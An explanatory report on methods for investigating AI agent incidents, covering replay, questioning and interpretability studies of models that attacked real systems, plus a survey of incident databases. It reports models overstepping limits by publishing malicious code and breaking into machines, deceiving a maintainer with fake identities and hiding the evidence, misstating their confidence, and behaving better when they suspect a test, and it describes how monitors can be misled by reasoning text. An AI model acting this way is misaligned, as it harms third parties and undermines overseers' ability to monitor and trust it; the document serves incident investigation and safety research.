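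Most of this evidence fits both an agent acting alone and one following orders:

| Evidence | If the agent acted alone | If the operator ordered the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 59 hours of continuous activity | Expected | Expected, since an agent can keep working after one message |
| Long posts written too fast for a person | Expected | Expected |
| Combative personality file | Helps to explain the attack | The operator could have written it for this purpose or made it up afterwards |
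| Apology and no further attacks | Plausible | Plausible if the operator told it to stop |
| Operator's denial | Expected | Expected |

Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a person had posed as an agent. The speed and hours of activity justify the 5 per cent estimate, but they do little to show whether the operator directed or approved the attack. The difference between the first two estimates therefore depends largely on the operator's account and on guesses about motive, such as Shambaugh's argument that a troll would probably have attacked more than once.

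Even if the operator's account is true, the post was not purely the agent's own idea, because the operator had told it to blog often and to answer people without asking. On Gruber and Hilgert's scale, the attack would be closer to "derived by interpretation" than to "initiated by the agent". If the account can't be trusted, the attack's origin is indeterminate.

AI Investigations calls this a reference case for "structurally impossible" attribution. That seems too strong, because the session transcript and earlier versions of SOUL.md may have been on the operator's virtual machine. The model developers might also have held some of the messages, but the operator had switched between several developers' models so that none of the developers would see everything. The operator chose what to release and did not include their messages to the agent from before the attack.

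## Testing the agent's own conduct

Outsiders could not test why MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh, because the operator kept the transcript private. An investigator who has the transcript and can still run the model can return a copy of the agent to the moment before the harm, question it and change what it sees. The investigator is trying to find out whether the agent knew that its developer or user would object, since that distinguishes misalignment from a mistake.

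| Method | What the investigator does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | Reads the model's reasoning before each action | The text reflects what led to the action |
| Questioning at a paused point | Cuts a copy of the transcript at one step, adds a question and collects many answers | The model can report why it is acting, and does so honestly |
| Replay | Runs the model many times from one step | The same model and inputs are still available |
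| Edited replay | Changes one element and compares the results | The edit changes only what the investigator meant to change |
| Examining internal activity | Translates the numbers inside the model into words | The translation is accurate |

Anthropic used all five in 2026 to investigate break-ins by its own models, and changed its conclusion as a result.

### Two verdicts on the same incidents

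The break-ins happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to get into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The prompt set no limits on where the models could look, and Anthropic had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

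| Model | What it did | How it described its targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, then entered a security company's database with a leaked credential | Parts of a simulated internet |
| An internal research model | Broke into a neighbouring system after its own target shut down | Other contestants' machines in a sealed replica of the internet |
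| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | A real company taking part in the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took over a third party's machine after accidentally cutting off its own target | Machines set up for the exercise |

In July, when it knew of the first three incidents, Anthropic judged them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had mostly treated what they found as part of the exercise, and the newest model had stopped when it recognised a real company. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) was attributing the incidents to two alignment problems as well as poor operational security.

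Anthropic published the evidence for the change on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The assessment found biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence selectively to justify what they were doing, and recklessness, in which they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It still thought that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet.

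The number of incidents changed too. Anthropic's July search covered 141,006 runs but missed a set of transcripts that included the Opus 4.6 incident. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. Four incidents are a small test of the search, however. Even if they were a random sample of such incidents, a search that found all four could still, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, be missing as many as 53 per cent of them overall.

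### Reading the chain of thought

Mythos 5 took about 1,880 actions and reached the real internet at about action 30. By action 69 it had decided to publish a malicious package under a name that, according to a document in the exercise, one of the target's users would install. At action 81 it wrote that the protection on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82 it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, then wrote that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

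Its reasons for treating the environment as staged were poor. It did not recognise the authorities behind the websites' security certificates, which were genuine, and it took the date, 2026, as a sign of staging. It needed a phone number to open an email account and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one, but then found a free email provider. It published the package at about action 1,400, and 15 outside machines installed it. Some of these were security scanners, which it described as part of the exercise.

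This reasoning appears to describe a mistake, though reasoning text can be incomplete, and a model can in good faith write down a conclusion it reached by bad reasoning. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading.

To test whether the model could have recognised real systems, Anthropic showed each tool output from the run, on its own, to a separate copy of Mythos 5 and asked whether the output came from a real system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be probably real. In the original run, the model clearly labelled new evidence as real only three times, or in about 1 per cent of cases. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation in 72 per cent of cases and ignored the question in the other 27 per cent.

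This shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, so a lack of technical knowledge can't explain the original run, but it doesn't show that the model recognised the evidence at the time. The copies were answering a direct question that nobody asked during the run. They also hadn't seen the prompt's statement that there was no internet access, which gave the original agent a legitimate reason to doubt any single sign of a real system. That reason weakened as the signs accumulated, and Mythos 5 never ran a systematic check.

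The internal research model checked at length whether it was in a simulation and wrongly concluded that it was. Some of its evidence was ambiguous, such as replies that arrived implausibly fast. Separate copies judged 66 per cent of the evidence to be real, compared with 31 per cent in the original reasoning. When Anthropic replayed this stretch of the run, the model concluded 75 per cent of the time that it was in a simulation, so its error was typical.

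Written reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50 per cent when it saw only the messages, tool calls and results. With the internal research model, however, the monitor would have caught the incident only because the model had written about the harm in its reasoning. An investigator should therefore form a view from the actions alone before reading them alongside the reasoning. Anthropic's wider search could have the same weakness, because a Claude model reviewed the flagged transcripts and might have accepted an agent's claim that its surroundings were fake.

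### Questioning the agent at a paused point

Anthropic paused copies of Mythos 5's transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems:

| Point in the run | Answers acknowledging possible real-world impact |
|---|---|
| Shortly after deciding to upload the package | Up to about 88% |
| Until about action 170 | About 60% |
| From action 250 to the first context compaction, at about action 870 | 5% to 25% |
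| From then until the second compaction, including publication | Close to zero |
| After the second compaction, at about action 1,690 | About 40%, settling at 30% |

The 88 per cent figure is some of the best evidence that Mythos 5 had the relevant knowledge when it chose its plan. It isn't proof, because the question may have prompted a thought that the model did not have in the original run. The figure rose after the second compaction, when only the text in the model's context had changed, so these answers do not reveal a settled belief that the model carried through the run. An investigator who questioned the agent only at the moment of publication would have heard almost nothing but denials.

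The model's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of answers normally and in 27 per cent when the question came as a private note that operators would not see. Anthropic does not consider the effect large. The difference suggests that some answers did not simply report what the model had concluded, but it does not show which answers were honest, because a promise of privacy can lead the model to think that the questioner expects an admission.

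When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of cases the model withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7 per cent. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When challenged, it called this a "lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to 2 per cent or less. At least one of those answers misstated the model's confidence.

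Leading questions are as much of a problem with AI agents as with human witnesses. When asked whether it had permission to enter the real company's system, Opus 4.7 said yes 75 per cent of the time. Anthropic then asked who had granted permission, whether it covered a real company's live system, and what the model should do if it could not point to a specific grant. The model conceded in every answer that it had no permission. This shows that Opus 4.7 could work out the right answer with help, but it is weak evidence that the model knew during the attack that it had no permission.

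### Replaying the run

In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that its newest model, the internal research model, had stopped without being told to. In September, the company replayed that moment, letting the model take up to ten more actions each time. The model backed off in only 5.5 per cent of replays, so the original outcome had been lucky.

How lucky depends on what happens over a longer period. If the model had a fresh 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, the chance that it would stop within 100 actions would be

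1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 43 per cent

But if whatever kept it going in one set of ten actions also kept it going in the next, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

### Changing one thing at a time

An edited replay can test a proposed cause directly. If a false belief led to the harm, correcting the belief should reduce it. Anthropic tried this on three of the models:

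| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, as it was about to commit to the upload | Added signs that the system was real, such as certificate details | Statements that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%; the share of replays that went ahead stayed at about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica | No uploads by the original route; 22% of replays looked for a simulated one |
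| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% acted against the real company's system |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner saying that access was not permitted | 23%, almost all only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a user's note prohibiting access | 0% |
| Internal research model | Began its reasoning with a neutral sentence | 14% backed off |
| Internal research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | 100% backed off |

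The Mythos 5 result is strong evidence against the July explanation. The edits changed what the model wrote about its surroundings but left its conduct much the same, so its professed belief was probably not why it continued. The result still doesn't establish what the model knew in the original run. A reckless agent, one that sincerely believed the internet was a simulation but would have continued without that belief, would behave the same way.

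Mythos 5's response to the unambiguous line shows that it was not always indifferent to harming real systems. But the line contradicted the model's exact excuse, which ordinary network messages don't do, so the model could have taken it as a warning from whoever was running the exercise, not just as evidence.

The edits to Opus 4.7's transcript show that its conduct depended on whether it had permission, not on whether the company was real. This makes the conduct closer to a mistake, but a careless one, because the question of ownership or permission came up in its reasoning in only 1.5 per cent of replays.

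The neutral sentence in the internal model's replays is a control. Adding it raised the share of replays that backed off from 5.5 to 14 per cent, so interrupting the model's reasoning may have some effect whatever the interruption says. An investigator who tested only the statement about a real target would attribute all the change to its content.

An edit's effect also depends on its position. Anthropic replayed the lead-up to a harmful action by Mythos 5 and inserted, at different points, a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, in 55 per cent when one of its own turns followed the reminder, and in 40 per cent when three did. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. The distributor's engineer restricted the agent to test databases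 at the start of a long evening, so the instruction may have had little influence by 2.14 a.m., even if it was still in the agent's context.

### When alarming conduct has a benign cause

Edited replays can also support a more innocent explanation. In Rajamanoharan and Nanda's tests, clearer instructions were enough to stop models from disabling a shutdown mechanism, which would be surprising if the models had been trying to preserve themselves.

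An early version of Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to a stranger's machine, collected passwords and read someone's personal information. According to Anthropic, the model had realised that its task was impossible and tried to quit, but a fault in the scaffolding stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. Without this context, its actions could look like those of an agent out of control.

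Anthropic hasn't replayed this run with a working command, but a similar test on the internal research model supports the explanation. When the instructions let that model end an impossible task without penalty, it quit in every replay within four turns of finding that its target had gone down. An agent with no way to quit may therefore do things it would otherwise avoid. This doesn't fully excuse the early Opus 4.6, which considered in only 1 per cent of its reasoning passages that it might be attacking an unrelated party.

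### Examining the model's internal activity

A developer can also look inside the model for signs of something the model did not write. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder and the template lens to do this. The autoencoder turns the pattern of numbers inside the model at one point in the text into a paragraph of plain language. The template lens measures how closely such a pattern resembles the average pattern just before a particular word, such as "probably".

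In sentences where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the template lens found signs of uncertainty at 11.6 per cent of positions, against 8.2 per cent in comparable text. The autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the environment was real for 44 (19 per cent) of the 234 actions whose reasoning described it as simulated.

These results are consistent with the model having unexpressed doubts, but Anthropic treats them as weak evidence. The autoencoder's output can contain fabrications. The 19 per cent figure would also be more informative with a comparison figure for the same model in an environment that really was simulated, because the tool may describe realistic simulations as real.

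The evidence of rationalisation is even weaker. The autoencoder gave consistent signs of it in 103 of the 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, or about 4 per cent. One description read "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument that it could continue, so the tool may just have described that text.

For the internal research model, Anthropic added a comparison. It found signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target and then carried on. It found no reliable signs where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. Only 15 other answers to the same question said that the model would not attack a real target. If those 15 were the comparison group, Anthropic would find no signs in any of them about half the time, even if rationalisation were equally common in both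 groups.

A deployer such as the distributor would have to ask the developer to run these tests and could do little to check the results.

### Looking for the cause in training

A developer can trace the cause further back than anyone else, into the model's training. Anthropic found that during training, Mythos 5 had sometimes justified reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that a website was simulated. This happened in about 0.025 per cent of training episodes, mostly in faulty tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. The websites in those episodes really were simulated. A model trained almost entirely in simulations may assume that it is in one whenever it is unsure.

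Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible and one without. Staff found the version without them more usable, and Anthropic released it despite its slightly lower alignment scores. Later, Anthropic took a copy from midway through training, gave it a broader set of such exercises and scored its biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The copy's average improved from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

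Because both models came from the same copy, this is good evidence that the exercises reduce biased reasoning in tests. Anthropic now thinks leaving them out was a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour, but it has not identified a single root cause. The experiment doesn't show that the other version would have left PyPI alone.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

A second investigation of Mythos 5 began with different facts. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. In July 2026 it ran seven models on simulated networks, 122 times in all, and deliberately gave them internet access. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people or organisations in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 was the agent in nine of these, out of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI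 cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol was the agent in the other, out of its 35 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve the code, and when someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the change, and the Institute found no resulting harm. Anthropic had found no attempt to conceal evidence in its own four incidents.

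The set-up contributed here too, because some task prompts wrongly ruled out the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 attempted the prohibited route in seven of ten such runs. But the faulty prompts cannot be the whole explanation, because UK AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

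In August the Institute said it could not tell when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported experiments designed to find out. The researchers took the summary that context compaction produced just before the agent submitted its malicious code, and added information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools or asked it about the maintainer.

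After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every replay that resumed the task. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 replays.

This is stronger evidence than Anthropic's of a gap between what the model can work out and what it does. It still doesn't show that the model was thinking about harm when it acted. Explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems appeared in only 11 to 57 per cent of attacking runs, depending on the model. Mythos 5 may answer the question correctly when asked but never raise it unprompted. The size of the gap also depends on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

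In Anthropic's investigation, a single line stopped Mythos 5's upload to PyPI, while in the Institute's, 16 additions did not stop its attack on the maintainer. One possible explanation is the momentum effect, since Anthropic put its line in the latest tool output and the Institute's additions were part of a long summary. The tasks also differed, so position may not be the only reason.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the models gave about the maintainer. In one, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, even though many human programmers use such tools. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers interpret this as motivated reasoning, which is much the same as what Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

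The one-sidedness of the errors is only limited evidence. The maintainer was real, so a bad argument was always more likely to conclude that the maintainer was simulated. A better test would include a simulated maintainer, to see whether the model made as many errors in the opposite direction. The comparison with other models is more convincing. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

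### Why newer models behave better

Both organisations found that Anthropic's later models behaved better, but interpret this differently. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic ran its own exercise 150 times and counted any severely harmful act, including faking an identity or deceiving someone.

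| Model | UK AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: any severely harmful act |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not tested |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not tested |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Not tested |

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic's October assessment suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement. The Institute says it can't confidently attribute the improvement to alignment, because the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to recognise that somebody was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of such a test in 2 per cent of its runs. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave worse when it sees no sign of one.

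The two explanations could both be true, and neither organisation has measured how much each contributes. Anthropic's training experiment supports its explanation, but it measured behaviour in simulated tests, so the extra exercises could have taught the model to recognise tests as well as to respect limits. To separate the two, researchers would have to vary how strongly a model suspects it is being tested while keeping everything else the same.

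There is little public evidence of that kind on the newest model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's tools linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic published little about whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

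A low rate can have other causes too. When GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, the main reason in its chain of thought was usually a practical obstacle, such as failing to open an account, so its rate of zero is poor evidence of restraint.

### What these experiments cannot settle

In most of these replays another model invented the tool results, because real actions could have hurt someone. An agent that notices this may attack more freely because it thinks its targets are fake, or hold back because it thinks its ethics are being tested. In Anthropic's exercise, every run with a severely harmful act included a correct statement that the systems or the people were fake. GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89 per cent of the Institute's exercises, so Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their study of the incident.

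A replay that starts late also exaggerates an agent's willingness to do harm. Opus 5 frequently attacked when it took over Mythos 5's session just before the malicious submission, but it tried to deliver malicious code in only 1 per cent of the separate exercises. Taking over a plan already under way may explain much of the difference. To find out how likely an agent was to start misbehaving, an investigator has to begin the replay earlier, ideally from the original task.

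Anthropic also replayed single turns with other models, and their behaviour differed widely. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, it held back 23 per cent of the time and Opus 5 held back every time. But at the point where the internal research model began on its neighbours, Opus 5 almost never held back. Outsiders cannot run an internal research model or an early version of Opus 4.6, and a developer may withdraw a public model before an investigation finishes. Investigators should therefore ask the developer to keep the exact model version available as well as the records.

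Anthropic also used language models to classify thousands of outputs, more than its staff could check. It trusts comparisons more than absolute rates, because a classifier that is too strict will usually be too strict in both versions of a replay. That reasoning fails if the edit itself influences the classifier. For example, a classifier that can read a line stating that a server is real could rate the same action as worse.

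Chain-of-thought evidence may also become less useful. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Both investigations relied heavily on reasoning text, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood their incident without it.

METR, which has also investigated the OpenAI intrusion, agreed to review Anthropic's incidents independently. In October, the Institute was giving METR access to the UK transcripts. METR's findings on either case would be the first from an organisation that neither built the model nor ran the tests.

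The distributor could try an edited replay too, if the developer still offers the same model. Its investigator would start from the last recorded step before the eleven-minute gap and run the agent on a simulated database, 50 times with the database labelled "production" and 50 times with it labelled "test copy". If the agent deleted only the database labelled as a test copy, its conduct would depend on the label, and the investigator would look harder for something that had misled it. If it deleted both equally often, a misread label would be an unlikely explanation. Neither result would account for anything that reached the agent during the gap.

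## Comparing the case with incident databases

The distributor's investigator can't replay whatever reached the agent during the eleven-minute gap, but past incidents may suggest what to look for. Several public databases collect reports of harm involving AI. An investigator can search them for similar failures and for explanations that the team has overlooked, but they are a poor source for even a starting estimate of how common each cause is.

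### Looking for similar cases

A search for agents that deleted live data should find PocketOS and Replit, but less familiar cases may be more useful. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, describe several that users reported on the social network X. Each suggests something to check in the distributor's records:

| Reported case | What to check |
|---|---|
| Google's coding tool Antigravity, told to clear a cache, ran its delete command on a whole drive instead of one project folder | Whether the deletion command had the target the agent intended |
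| An agent that could not delete files because of a block found another way to delete them | Whether an earlier command failed that night |
| Claude wrote a message approving a deployment, went ahead, and later claimed that the user had sent the message | Who sent each approval, according to the scaffolding's own log |

These checks are worthwhile even if the users' stories aren't true. But a resemblance is weak evidence of cause, because the same kind of damage can happen in different ways. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that self-driving cars of the same model have crashed after braking unexpectedly on a highway and after misidentifying a stop sign. Many crash reports omit the technical details needed to tell which of the two happened.

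### How the databases collect and merge reports

Human editors run the AI Incident Database and accept reports of alleged harm and near harm, so an entry does not establish that the event happened as described. They file all reports of one event under a single incident number, and these numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026).

The OECD's monitor is automated. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how it processes events from a service that scans more than 150,000 news articles a day:

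1. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could.
2. The models then classify each article about an event separately, and the event takes the most common label.
3. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a language model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

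The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, so its data can't be used as independent confirmation of what the database contains. Paeth and colleagues mention AIAAIC, a repository of "incidents and controversies" that indexes similar public reports using its own methods.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
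| Source | News and other public reports | News articles | AI Incident Database |
| Who merges reports | Editors | Software and a language model | Nobody; it keeps the database's groupings |
| Who classifies | People, for some incidents | Language models | A language model |
| Size | Numbers up to 1618, July 2026 | About 17,000 incidents and hazards, September 2026 | Same incidents as the database |

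The OECD's total is about ten times larger partly because it includes warnings. The September 2026 entries in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* include a United Nations official's call for regulation and a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive. A single entry can also cover many events. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is one entry, based on news that another project had counted more than 300 incidents in a month.

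Merging reports of an event is hardest when the explanation changes later. The OECD's incident monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to be treated as a separate event. OpenAI's announcement about the Hugging Face intrusion came five days after Hugging Face's own, so an investigator might find only an entry about an unknown attacker. The OECD also doesn't verify the articles, so the monitor can repeat a newspaper's mistake about the cause.

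### What the editors say about uncertainty

Paeth and colleagues argue that uncertainty about cause, severity and timing is unavoidable when editors depend on public reports. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of fraud. Outsiders could not say exactly when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, and the harm continued long afterwards as children went into foster care. Editors must also choose between one entry for the whole scandal and one for each family, and the choice changes any count of causes.

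If a popular chatbot makes the same mistake with thousands of people, an incident database's editors can record the repeats as "variants" of one incident, meaning cases with the same causes, similar harm and the same system. This keeps the database manageable, but a cause that has harmed thousands may then count the same as one that has harmed a single person.

An entry's date and title may also mislead. The database's 2020 paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, explained that incidents had no titles because descriptions tend to change as people learn more. Incidents now have titles, which Atherton says the editors may revise. The OpenClaw inbox deletion happened in February 2026, but the database assigned its number, 1542, between May and July. According to the entry's title, the agent "reportedly tried" to delete the emails, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues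 say it deleted or archived hundreds.

Atherton also warns against reading the clusters in the database as a measure of how often harm occurs. The 148 incidents added between May and July include a cluster from Kosovo because he had searched for older local reports there. Only 11 of the 148 are in his group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Judging by their titles, at least six of those 11 involve an outsider who used or manipulated an AI system, and at least three do not. These numbers are far too small for the distributor to use in estimating how often an agent deletes data by mistake.

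### Coding the cause of one incident

*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) offers a way to record technical causes from incomplete reports. An annotator labels the system's goal, the methods it uses and the technical causes of its failure. The annotator marks each label "known" if they are nearly certain of it, or "potential" if they think it fits but are less sure.

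In Incident 72 of the AI Incident Database, which took place in 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man who had posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook with a photo of a bulldozer at his workplace. Facebook's software had translated the greeting into Hebrew as "attack them". According to the newspaper Haaretz, cited in the database's *Report 1301*, no Arabic-speaking officer read the post.

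Pittaras and McGregor take the goal directly from the reports. The method and cause below are illustrations of what an annotator might add:

| Part | Label | Confidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Translation | Known | The reports describe the feature |
| Method | Transformer neural network | Potential | Common in translation, but the report mentions only automatic translation software |
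| Failure cause | Distributional bias | Potential | The training data may have contained too little of the man's dialect, which only Facebook could check |

The annotator chooses a method and a cause by looking up earlier incidents with the same goal and combining their labels with expert knowledge. This helps when a report has few technical details, but the labels then aren't independent. If one annotator guesses that biased training data caused a translation error, the next is more likely to guess the same, so an investigator who counts the labels may count one guess several times.

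When Pittaras and McGregor had coded 41 incidents, 51 per cent of the labels were potential rather than known. They say goals are nearly always known. If every goal label was known, about 61 per cent of the labels for methods and causes were potential. By 2024, annotators had coded 188 of the database's 750 or more incidents in this way.

The database's label for a cause may be too broad to guide an investigation. Ezell and colleagues note that the database attributes a Korean chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to distributional bias. With more information, an investigator could ask whether the instructions given to the people rating the chatbot's answers caused the bias.

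The taxonomy also covers only technical causes. In Incident 72, the police's failure to have an Arabic speaker read the post was as necessary to the arrest as the bad translation, but the taxonomy has no code for it. Pittaras and McGregor planned to add other perspectives later. Until an annotator adds them, a search by failure cause will tend to direct investigators to faults in the software rather than to the decisions of the people using it.

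### Whether people and models agree

Researchers often measure agreement between two classifiers with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a test in which two experts and eight language models classified 10 incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues ran a similar test on 52 posts.

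| What they rated | Agreement between two people | Models' agreement with the people's consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm (MIT) | 0.31 | Several models matched or exceeded 0.31 |
| Risk level under the EU AI Act (MIT) | 0.56 | Four of eight models scored below 0 with the original instructions |
| Strength of evidence for scheming (Shaffer Shane and colleagues) | 0.70 | 0.77 for the best model, Claude Opus 4.6 |

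After the MIT team clarified its instructions, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human score on every type of classification. But the team developed the clarifications on the same 10 incidents, so the model may do worse on new ones. The team plans to keep a separate set of incidents for later checks. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) reports an earlier spot check of the tracker, which found that about 20 per cent of incidents might have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

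The human score of 0.70 compares one person with another, while Opus 4.6's 0.77 compares the model with a consensus, which evens out individual differences. Another expert might also have scored above 0.70 against the consensus, so the two scores don't establish that Opus 4.6 is better than a human expert.

None of these tests measures whether the classifications are correct. The MIT reviewers had to rely on the reports alone, so if a report was wrong about what happened, two reviewers could agree and both be wrong. Agreement on the tracker's causal categories is also of limited help, because those categories don't distinguish a misread file from an excessive permission. They record whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment.

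### Apparent scheming in public transcripts

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but they also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only misaligned or only covert. They searched X for posts that mentioned AI and contained either a term related to scheming or an expression of shock or fear. Each post also had to include an image or a link to a chatbot conversation.

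| Stage, 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after a cheap language model removed the clearly irrelevant ones | 183,420 |
| Posts that Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

A score of 5 means the post contains clear evidence of suspicious behaviour and an ordinary error is a less plausible explanation. But the evidence may be partial, the behaviour may be minor, or the post's credibility may be doubtful. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5. Only 30 scored 7 or more, and none scored 9.

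The researchers could not verify many of the cases. They say nobody can doctor a shared link to a conversation, but a screenshot can be fake, and even a genuine one may leave out the instructions that explain what the agent did. Opus 4.6 was told to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors, which should have removed some false reports.

But even a very low error rate could matter at this scale, because only about one in 200 of the screened posts scored 5 or more. If Opus 4.6 wrongly gave such a score to one irrelevant post in 400, those mistakes would make up about half of the 895. A test on 52 hand-picked posts is much too small to detect such an error rate.

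The agent's attack on the Matplotlib maintainer scored 8 out of 9, the highest in the study. The researchers concluded, partly from the instructions that the operator chose to release, that strategic misalignment appeared to explain the attack better than malicious prompting. They also list the OpenClaw inbox deletion as misalignment, but at least the first deletions may have been a mistake if compaction removed the owner's instruction. They acknowledge that limited ability may explain several of the more serious harms better than scheming does, including the database deletions and the AWS outage.

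The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while the number of posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7-fold. More misbehaviour could explain the difference, but so could wider use of agents or a growing habit of posting good evidence. The Loss of Control Observatory, which continues this monitoring, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to Eastern Eye. The June figure was well below the 319 in the month to 12 March, so the rise has not been steady if the Observatory's method is unchanged.

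An investigator can use the study to find kinds of behaviour they might not have considered. The study can't show how common misbehaviour is relative to accidents, because the researchers set out to exclude accidents.

### How reporting changes the apparent mix of causes

Databases that do include accidents can still give the wrong proportions. People are more likely to write about an agent that appears to have lied than about one that read an outdated file. Suppose that 90 accidents and 10 cases of misbehaviour occur, and that people report 1 per cent of the accidents and 20 per cent of the misbehaviour. The expected numbers of reports are

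90 × 0.01 = 0.9 accidents

10 × 0.20 = 2 cases of misbehaviour

Misbehaviour then forms 2 / 2.9, or about 69 per cent, of the database, although it was 10 per cent of what happened.

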